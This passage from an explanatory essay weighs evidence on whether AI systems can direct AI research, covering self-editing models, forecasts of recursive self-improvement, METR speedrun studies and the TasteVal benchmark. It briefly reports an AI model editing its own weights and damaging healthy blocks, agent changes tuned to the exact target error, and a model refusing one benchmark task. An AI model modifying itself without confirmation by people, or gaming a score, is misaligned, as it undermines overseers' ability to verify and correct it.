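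The edits also fixed the model's habit of reaching the right answer and then failing to stop. It once repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. The best edit raised a single setting by the same amount in all 48 layers of one type, and the model then finished more answers before running out of tokens. The edit probably did little to improve its mathematical ability. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the paper's automated newsroom, describes similar work at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited a much smaller model. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, but Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

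In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote part of a copy of the model with random numbers, so that the copy solved nothing, and asked the undamaged model to repair it. The model identified the damaged block among hundreds, and its repair brought accuracy back to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. But it also misinterpreted its results, concluding that the damage was widespread, and changed 19 healthy blocks. Its change to the damaged block alone would have restored accuracy to 55%.

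Three smaller models from the same family either made no edit or broke themselves. The researchers conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they report only one self-editing session for each smaller model, and the largest model failed in most of its sessions. As of 26 November 2026, The Rio Times had found no independent replication, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed. The researchers want a person to confirm every self-edited model before anyone uses it.

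| What the system can change | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Weight-editing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its prompts, tools and workflow | Yes | Yes | No |
| The procedure that suggests changes | No | Yes | No set procedure, as the model reasons it out each time |
| Which earlier version to build on | No, a fixed lottery decides | No, except in early trials | No, it always starts from the original |
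| The model's weights | No | No | Yes, with a few exceptions |
| What counts as an improvement | No | No | No |

### If most progress is incremental

None of these systems could run a laboratory's research programme, but people who expect AI to direct research see them as early versions of systems that could. Their main reason is that they think research consists largely of work that AI systems already do well.

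Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this argument at length in *Automating AI Research* (May 2026). He calls most of the cycle of scaling a system up, seeing what breaks and fixing it "meat and potatoes" engineering. He argues that even choosing which settings to vary can be partly automated, since programs were searching for better network designs long before chatbots. He accepts that AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks it can improve itself without them, only more slowly.

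Clark supports this with a series of benchmarks. On one that tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers from their code, the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a set of past machine-learning competitions, it rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months. Agents did less well at training a small open model to do better on a given benchmark, which is the task closest to building a successor. In April 2026, models trained by the best agents averaged 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human experts. In all of these tests, someone had already set the agent's goal.

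Hyperdimensional adds a reason to think plenty of incremental work remains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that each laboratory makes its training about four times as efficient every year with people directing the research. These gains come from many separate improvements, and an AI system might find more of them by searching widely, even if it never has a brilliant idea. The essay also gives the opposing view that each further gain is harder to achieve than the last.

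The premise of this argument also supports leaving direction to people, so the argument alone does not favour AI-directed research. Incremental work still involves choices. When a larger model breaks in five places, someone has to decide which fault matters and whether the fix worked. The case for AI-directed research therefore needs a further reason to think that an AI system can make those choices well, or that people cannot make enough of them.

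### Taste as a skill that models acquire

Anthropic considers the first possibility in a passage headed "What if we're wrong?". The obvious objection to its evidence is that people still choose what to work on, and that this choice matters most. Anthropic replies that research taste may be like other abilities that models once lacked and later acquired, such as explaining why a joke is funny, working out what another person believes or solving riddles about language. It also points to early tests in which its models got better at suggesting a researcher's next step.

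Anthropic hedges this argument from precedent, saying it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgement. In one future it describes, more compute and data cannot produce a great researcher's judgement, and progress stalls until someone has a new idea. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because the abilities it can measure have kept improving. But taste is among the hardest abilities to measure, so trends in the others are weaker evidence about it.

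The precedents are also easier cases because people have written a great deal about jokes and riddles, and anyone can check an answer within seconds. Far less text explains why a researcher dropped one idea and pursued another, and the value of that choice may not become clear for months. A closed loop could supply some of the missing material, since it records every proposal, including the bad ones, with its result. Developers could in principle train a model on thousands of these records, and it might get good at predicting which edit will raise a score. But the records would contain little evidence about whether the score was worth raising, because people chose it.

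### More lines of inquiry than people can follow

Alternatively, people may become too slow to make all the decisions. Hyperdimensional predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems. Clark points out that agents already manage other agents, some acting as directors or critics and others as engineers.

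Suppose 100 agents work around the clock and each finishes an experiment every four hours. They produce 600 results a day. A researcher who needs 20 minutes to read a result and choose the next experiment can handle 24 in an eight-hour day, so the laboratory needs 25 researchers who do nothing else. With 10,000 agents it needs 2,500. It could hire them, leave agents idle, or let AI systems make most of the choices. (The numbers are invented.)

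This is the strongest part of the case for delegating small decisions. It is weaker for large decisions, which come up only a few times a year however many agents a laboratory runs. The example also assumes that the laboratory has enough compute to run 600 experiments a day. If compute is scarce, the laboratory will run fewer experiments and choosing good ones will matter more, so human judgement will be worth waiting for if it is better than the AI's. Compute also affects whether AI-directed research would speed itself up.

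Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents, has a more ambitious reason to want many lines of inquiry. He argues for open-ended search, in which a system keeps looking for new and harder problems instead of stopping at a fixed goal. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article for Der Spiegel, he compares such algorithms to scientists, who check whether the data support a hypothesis and then select the next experiment. Such a system keeps even variants that look unpromising, because a later discovery may depend on them.

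The two dips in the Darwin Gödel Machine's best lineage support his view on a small scale. But people had chosen the benchmark, so the search was open-ended only about how to reach a higher score. Clune's company, Recursive Superintelligence, has raised more than $650 million to build an AI system that also poses its own research questions. It has said little about how it will do this. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that the main obstacle is verification. He said the loop may stop after one round if a system cannot verify whether its output is any good.

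### Forecasts and targets

Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that AI research with no human involvement will arrive by the end of 2028, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He does not expect it in 2026 and gives it a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. These are personal estimates based on public benchmarks, each of which he admits has flaws, and the 60% figure is not calculated from the benchmark scores.

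Clune is much more cautious about the next few years, although his company depends on the idea. In July 2026 he gave self-improving AI about a 10% chance within two years and 50% within five. The two may have slightly different systems in mind, but Clark's figure for 2027 is still three times Clune's for the middle of 2028. Both work for companies that would benefit if investors believed them, so their agreement that self-improving AI could come soon is weaker evidence than it would be from two disinterested experts.

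OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this date is a target, not a forecast. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous target, the research intern, on time. But people define the intern's tasks, so this is weak evidence of how long it will take to automate choosing the tasks. OpenAI plans for people to supervise the automated researcher, though the system could still direct the work if people only approved its choices.

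Clark also makes a nearer-term prediction that outsiders may be able to check. He expects that within a year or two of his essay, someone will demonstrate a model that trains its successor from end to end. He thinks this will probably happen with a model well below the frontier, where training is cheaper and fewer people have already worked on every detail.

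## The case that models can carry out research but not direct it

Sceptics of AI-directed research expect models to keep struggling to choose problems and judge results, because the training that made them good at carrying out research works under conditions that are rarely present in directing it.

### Progress where answers are easy to check

Reinforcement learning works well for code and much of mathematics, where developers can check a model's answers automatically, but nobody can write such a check for whether a team picked the right problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, which makes it harder to train for.

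Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, build on this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They expect agents to keep making AI systems faster and cheaper, since speed and cost are easy to measure. But they don't think such gains will add up to broad self-improvement, partly because agents did badly on two open research questions that Kapoor and Narayanan gave them.

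Sceptics also argue that the slowest part of research limits the speed of the whole. As an invented example, if human judgement takes up a fifth of a project's time and AI makes everything else a hundred times faster, the project goes less than five times faster. If judgement takes up only a twentieth, the project goes about 17 times faster. Anthropic thinks setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so much of its disagreement with the sceptics is about how large this share is.

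METR's review of Anthropic is some evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's view. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that this finding covers the next 12 months and that METR has no confidence in it. METR also warned that its index of Anthropic's progress measures easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect.

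Most benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark the answers, as Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR tried to include more judgement in its November 2026 tests. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design result matters more here because deciding what to measure is part of directing research.

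Ease of checking does not fully explain agents' results, though. In figures OpenAI published the same month, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs. They succeeded at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models, even though such code is fairly easy to test.

Kapoor and Narayanan say they will watch how far AI can advance through gains on checkable tasks alone. They will also watch how quickly targeted training, or better software around the model, can fix the lack of judgement they saw in agents. They plan to repeat their tests regularly, but have not named a result that would change their minds.

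### Few, late and costly lessons

Even if developers agreed on how to measure good research direction, they would have few examples to train on. An agent that runs five-minute experiments one after another, around the clock, gets 288 graded results a day. A hypothetical laboratory with 20 teams, each choosing a new problem every three months, would make only 80 such choices a year. The results of these choices are also harder to learn from, because a good choice can fail through poor execution or bad luck.

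A laboratory may also have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows whether a change to pre-training works in a frontier model, according to a July study of how agents and people compare for the same money (METR, 2026). Small experiments are cheaper but can mislead, because some of the most valuable improvements help large models much more than small ones. A model trained on small experiments might therefore learn to undervalue those improvements.

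Public records of research leave out most of the search for ideas that work. METR interviewed two prolific contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Both had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One reported spending 40 hours reading and experimenting to produce a single short patch. An AI judge that saw the code and the related discussion estimated that the patch had taken about seven hours. A model that learns from the published patch would learn what worked, but little about how its author found it.

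This argument is weaker for the large laboratories, which can keep logs of their failures. Taste learned on quick experiments might also carry over to slow ones. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that the best model needed less than half as much experimental compute as human experts to reach the same score, though the tasks were designed to give quick feedback. Sceptics would want to see the same result on problems where feedback takes months.

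### New ideas and known ones

Sceptics also argue that large advances need new ideas, while models mostly recombine known ones. The speedrun's public history offers a way to examine this claim. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

In April, METR (2026) used Claude to help classify every record by how non-obvious its idea was. A shallow record might adopt a new software library or change one setting, while a moderate one adapts a known method in a way that takes expertise. A deep record contains a novel idea or an unexpected borrowing from another field. METR reserved "breakthrough" for new research that others widely adopted, such as Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun and later used to train much larger models.

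Shallow and moderate records together account for a speed-up of about 21 times, and the deeper ones for the remaining factor of roughly 1.5. Many of the shallow records depended on deep work elsewhere, so this split is weaker evidence than it seems that progress is mostly incremental. One shallow record gained 30% by switching to a newly released library, and building that library was the hard part. Imports like this also became less common. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention of its own, compared with a third of the later ones.

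Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow to moderate, and none as an invention. One agent did find that the training code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. METR does not conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because four randomly chosen recent human records might look much the same. It also does not know how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

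People still seem to supply most of the important ideas at OpenAI. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in Russian, the company's specialists mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Post-training and safety staff gave people all the credit. Pre-training staff were less categorical, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

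Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the obstacle is the architecture of language models. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an intelligent machine needs a "world model", a component that predicts the results of possible actions so the machine can compare plans before acting. He doubts that learning to predict text is enough to produce one. If he is right, more practice at research may not help models much, because choosing an experiment well requires some idea of how it will turn out. His view would be weaker if reasoning models could reliably predict experimental results.

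### The apple-picking model

Quick early gains from agents need not continue. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree, with an agent as a cheap, fast robot that can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples still on it is

λe^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H·x_H)

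Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast as people do for the same money (λ = 0.4, r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1, all invented values). The table shows the share of apples picked if the whole budget goes to either the agent or people.

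| Budget | Agents only | People only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 38% | 26% |
| 5 | 40% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |

The agent is far ahead at first, but people catch up at a budget of about 5. Doubling the agent's budget from there adds almost nothing, so two runs of the same agent are not worth twice as much as one. The best plan for a budget of 10 is to spend on agents until an extra dollar would do as much good spent on people, which happens at about 1.8, and to spend the rest on people. This picks 71% of the apples, compared with 63% for people alone.

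In this model, a new agent produces a one-time jump, after which progress returns to the human pace until a better agent arrives. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur together in practice because companies release models so often. The model also allows for recursive self-improvement. If agents' discoveries make agents more capable, progress can sustain itself as long as enough new discoveries lie just beyond their current abilities. For this to happen, each doubling in the length of task that agents can complete would have to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation.

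Much of the evidence for this view comes from early 2026. Andrej Karpathy, who created autoresearch, let it try about 700 changes over two days. It kept about 20, which together made training roughly 11% faster. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not yet groundbreaking research. On another benchmark, an agent made one program 142 times faster by replacing ordinary Python with calls to a standard library, a technique a good programmer would know.

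Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as anything an agent can find, so their model could explain almost any single success after the fact. Its prediction of sharply diminishing returns is more informative, because repeated runs of the same agent could prove it wrong. The model also covers only agents working alone, though much of AI's value in 2026 came from helping people. Its calibration is loose too, since they put an agent's contribution to a well-studied problem at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another.

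### What $10,000 buys

METR's July study tested the model's prediction on the speedrun. It measured each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and people would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below that budget.

METR first estimated what it costs for people to make training 1% faster. The two contributors it interviewed had spent about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. After considering other evidence, METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve a training recipe that already took under 90 seconds to run.

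GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their versions. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's rate, spending $10,000 on people would have produced a speed-up of about 4%.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought them less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried around 650 variants, most of them permutations of a few settings. It also found from its logs that data was loading slowly and rewrote the loading code, and the maintainer liked this change best. Some of the rejected changes worked only because the agent had tuned them to the exact target error.

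The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If 1% costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, because it left out most of the time people spend thinking and talking about ideas. It also gave the agents so much compute that experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Cheaper experiments would make agents better value, but METR doubts they would lead to a much larger speed-up. One contributor told METR that people were short of ideas rather than compute.

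Agents with more compute have done better in a related contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and restricts what entrants can change. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks and lowered the record from the best human result of 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement. The company reports that both agents set new records in every session.

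An expenditure horizon exists only because returns currently fall faster for spending on agents than for spending on people. METR says that if this stopped being true across the work of building frontier models, many definitions would count AI research as automated. That result would not be enough for Kapoor and Narayanan, because the measure works only on problems where people have already decided how to score the results.

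## Can a reasoning model choose the next experiment well?

After someone has picked a problem and a way to score it, a researcher still has to decide what to try next. Anthropic tested models on this by comparing their suggestions with decisions its researchers had made. P-Zero Research had models and human experts run the same projects and compared the results. As of late 2026, the best models seem to choose experiments about as well as experts, and possibly better, but only where the goal is clear and feedback is quick.

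### Anthropic's detour test

Between January and March 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. From these work sessions, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher took a direction that sent the session off course for a while. It gave various Claude models the record of the session up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

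Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

It would be easy to conclude that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The 64% figure doesn't support this, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally good researchers. Each makes the right choice at 80 moments out of 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. At the 20 moments when Ana goes wrong, Ben will be right about 16 times, so he beats her 80% of the time. If someone picked Ben's 20 mistakes instead, Ana would beat him 80% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

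Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like-for-like. In a footnote, it reports repeating the test at 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. At those moments, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two results allow a rough estimate of how a model would do across all decisions. Suppose researchers choose badly in a share w of their decisions, and the model wins 64% of those comparisons and 20% of the rest. It wins half of all comparisons when 0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) = 0.5, or w ≈ 0.68. Researchers would have to choose badly in more than two-thirds of their decisions for the model to win most comparisons, which seems unlikely. The estimate is crude, since many decisions fall between the two sets and the 20% figure covers several models, but it suggests that researchers who always followed the model's suggestion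 would have done worse overall.

Another problem is that the judge was given the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to estimate where the model's untried suggestion would have led. An untested idea may look better than a known failure and worse than a known success, which could have raised the 64% and lowered the 20%. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model was tested on the same moments and the judge had the same information each time, though a Claude judge might still favor newer Claude models' answers for reasons unrelated to their quality. Anthropic calls the improvement an "early signal".

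### Separating the choice of experiment from the coding

TasteVal, the October 2026 benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research, avoids the hindsight problem because it runs the experiments that models propose. The model under test, called the Researcher, chooses experiments and interprets the results but cannot write or run experiment code. A second agent, the Coder, implements each experiment and reports the numbers. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8.

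Human experts directed the same Coder, which was not told whether a person or a model had written its instructions. A better final score should therefore come from better choices of experiment, not better programming.

This only works if the Coder adds no ideas of its own. If a Researcher just said "try a better filter", a capable Coder could make up for the vague request with a clever design. To prevent this, a monitoring model rejects any request that leaves research decisions to the Coder. A second monitoring model rejects reports in which the Coder interprets the results or suggests what to do next.

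The benchmark has eight tasks, including choosing data for pre-training, fine-tuning existing models, modelling human preferences and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models cannot learn the answers, but they published one task they did not use. In it, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and picks 500 million to train a small model. The score is the model's loss on good-quality text, averaged with equal weight across the nine languages.

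The task is difficult because the amount of text varies so much between languages. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. In one example of a first experiment, the Researcher asks for an equal share of each language, about 55.5 million unfiltered tokens. The Zulu text has to be repeated between four and five times to fill its share. After seeing the loss for each language, the Researcher has to decide what to do next. It could, for example, remove spam and menus from the larger languages, or test whether repeating the Zulu text so often does more harm than good.

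Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a GPU widely used to train AI models, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so a Researcher can think while the GPU is idle without using up its computing time. It sees each submission's score on a validation set. Its final result comes from a separate test set whose scores it never sees, so it gains less from tuning a model to quirks of the validation data.

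Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This makes the comparison demanding for the models, because their results are averages over six attempts per task.

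### The compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower final score. They count the hours the better attempt took to reach that score, and the full 40 hours for the worse one. A model whose final score matches what the expert had reached after 10 hours gets 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

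They combine results with a geometric mean, which suits ratios. If a model has a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another, its geometric mean is the square root of 4 × 0.25, or 1. An ordinary average would give about 2.1 and make the model look twice as efficient as the expert, even though its advantage on one task cancels its disadvantage on the other.

Once a model has passed the expert's final score, comparing it with the expert shows how quickly it reached that score but not how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with a reference released at about the same time (GPT-4, the expert baseline or Claude Opus 5.0). They then convert the result into expert units, using models that can be compared with both the reference and the expert baseline. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, is converted from a comparison with Opus 5.0. The conversion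 adds uncertainty, but comparing every model directly with the experts gives nearly the same rate of growth.

A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same GPU. This differs from getting it in the same time on half as many GPUs, because when experiments run in parallel, the results of one can't be used to plan the others.

### Results against the experts

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, eight of which are shown in the table. The interval is a 95% range that allows for the small number of tasks and attempts. On the final score, a deliberately naive solution gets 0 and the expert's result gets 1. The score does not account for how much compute the model used.

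| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

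The experts would have needed about 7% of o1's 40 hours, or just under three hours, to match its final score. Opus 5.5 reached expert-level results with less than half the experts' compute, though its true advantage could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and Astra include a multiplier of 1, so neither is clearly better than the experts. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the tasks, and scoring everyone on the other seven gives it a multiplier of 2.25.

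An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the GPU, compared with $9,123 for an expert. On the four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, the model outscored people for less money throughout. This looks quite different from METR's NanoGPT speedrun test, where people became better value than Opus 4.8 at a budget of about $3,300 or less.

Opus 5.5 is a newer model, which probably explains some of the difference. But contributors had already set dozens of records on the speedrun before METR's agents started, while TasteVal's problems were new to everyone. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, nobody had yet picked the low branches on TasteVal. So a model could do very well on TasteVal and still struggle to improve a recipe that experts have worked on for two years.

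Separating the roles might also have held models back, since a Researcher that cannot see the code may miss things. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder, a difference that could easily be chance. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often.

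They did not run the same check on people, who may have lost more from the arrangement. Experts are used to looking at their own code, and the monitor rejected about six of their requests in each of the best attempts, mostly for being too vague. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU-hours, so the experts seem to have learned the format as they went. Rejected requests used no GPU time, though, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not think this clearly disadvantaged the experts.

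### Why efficiency grew faster than final scores

Among models that were at the frontier when released, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The change coincides with the release of GPT-5.2. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in this trend than in any single model's multiplier. When they varied the method, such as by dropping the two newest models, the typical estimate of the later doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Still, the fast trend covers less than a year and only about three doublings.

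Final scores doubled only every 14.6 months (interval 8.4 to 29.8), with no statistically significant speed-up. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the final score rose only about 1.6-fold.

Both trends can hold because research has diminishing returns. An expert usually finds the large improvements early and spends much of the budget on small ones. If a model finishes slightly higher, an expert may therefore need many more hours to match it. The next table uses invented numbers for an expert whose progress slows in this way.

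| Model's final score | When the expert reached that score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 hours | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 4 hours | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 40 hours | 1.00 |

Doubling the final score from 0.25 to 0.50 raises the multiplier only 1.6-fold, but doubling it again to 1.00 raises the multiplier tenfold. Even if final scores grew at a constant rate, the multiplier would accelerate as models approached the expert's level.

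This might explain part of the change in December 2025. Models may have kept getting better at choosing experiments at much the same rate, rather than suddenly improving, and reached the stretch where each small gain is worth many hours of an expert's compute. The multiplier also began to rise faster relative to general capability, doubling with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. That rules out the simplest explanation, that general capability just grew faster, but it fits either a sudden improvement in choosing experiments or a steady one that reached this stretch.

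The multiplier is more useful to a laboratory short of compute, because reaching the same result in half the time frees the GPU for other work. Final scores matter more to a laboratory that wants the best model from a fixed budget. By that measure, Opus 5.5 improved on the naive solution by 14% more than the experts did, a much smaller lead than you would expect from the multiplier of 2.3. Forecasts of self-improving AI depend heavily on which of these trends they use.

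### What models and experts did with the budget

Older models tended to find one working solution and then adjust its settings, while newer ones keep finding improvements for longer. 21% of GPT-5's attempts got better after the first 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

Even strong models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. Training runs with the same recipe but different random seeds give slightly different results, because the seed determines things like the model's starting parameters. In the best human attempts among the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and ignored any single-run gain smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

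The researcher has to make this judgement in the duplicate-filter project. The filter seemed to lower the loss from 3.30 to 3.24. If repeated runs of the old recipe ranged from 3.26 to 3.34, a single run at 3.24 would be weak evidence that the filter helped. A researcher that kept the filter anyway would base later experiments on a result that might be luck.

The experts also worked in smaller steps. In their best attempts, they proposed about 49 experiments on average, twice as many as Opus 5.5, and usually changed one thing at a time. They cancelled about five experiments per attempt. Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs into one experiment and rarely stopped an experiment early unless something had broken.

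It is a bit surprising that models with these habits could match or beat the experts. Carelessness about noise may do little harm on TasteVal, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed its scoring to have little noise. Mistaking luck for progress would probably do more harm in research with noisier measurements.

Opus 5.0 did better with more reasoning. Its multiplier was 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium one and 1.29 at the highest. The model was the same at each setting, so the gain must come from how much it reasoned during the task. This is some of the most direct evidence that reasoning improves the choice of experiments.

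Jaffe and Sherburn then required Opus 5.0 to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could idle while an experiment ran. It began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results, set conditions for abandoning an experiment and search the literature more widely. On six tasks, this made it about 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary highest setting, but it cost 53% more. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this last gain could be due to chance.

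### Known ideas in new combinations

None of this required original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a Claude model with web access label 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, by how much each one departed from published work.

| Label | What the submission does | In the duplicate-filter project (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe with different settings | Uses a standard filter and tries several strengths |
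| Composed | Combines published methods that nobody has put together in this way | Joins a known filter to a known method of ordering pages |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one published method | Rebuilds the filter so that it treats computer code differently |
| Invented | Includes a component that does not exist in the literature | Detects duplicates by a principle nobody has published |

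No submission counted as Invented. The labeller also checked about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient tenth of attempts, including failures, and found no inventions. More efficient attempts tended to be more adventurous. Most submissions were Tuned among attempts with a multiplier below 0.5 and Composed among those above it. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol.

The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. The models' results fit the sceptics' view that models mostly recombine known ideas, but the experts did the same. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for invention, or these problems may not reward it. The labels also depend on one model's ability to find earlier work and recognise something new. The test therefore shows that models can match experts without inventing anything, but not whether they are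 worse than people at inventing. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend may slow if further progress requires deeper ideas.

### When nobody supplies the score

In most of TasteVal, the Researcher can check its progress after every submission. Researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure, and a bad one can misdirect months of work. To see how much the models relied on the score, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher had no access to the validation set and knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked.

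On these tasks, the multiplier fell by roughly half for both models, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts did not attempt the harder versions and might have lost half their efficiency too.

Both models made their own test sets in nearly every attempt. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but its results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data would look like and searched for public datasets that matched. The researcher in the duplicate-filter project did something similar when she asked for a second test set.

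So the newer model was better at deciding what to measure, at least on these tasks. But both models lost about the same proportion of their efficiency, so there is no sign that newer models are becoming less dependent on a supplied score.

### How far the result carries

TasteVal covers only part of research direction, because people chose all eight problems. Jaffe and Sherburn say their trend will overstate progress in research taste if models improve more slowly at picking problems than at the skills TasteVal tests. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) go further than the evidence when they describe TasteVal as measuring AI's ability to direct its own research. In their own political economy test, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

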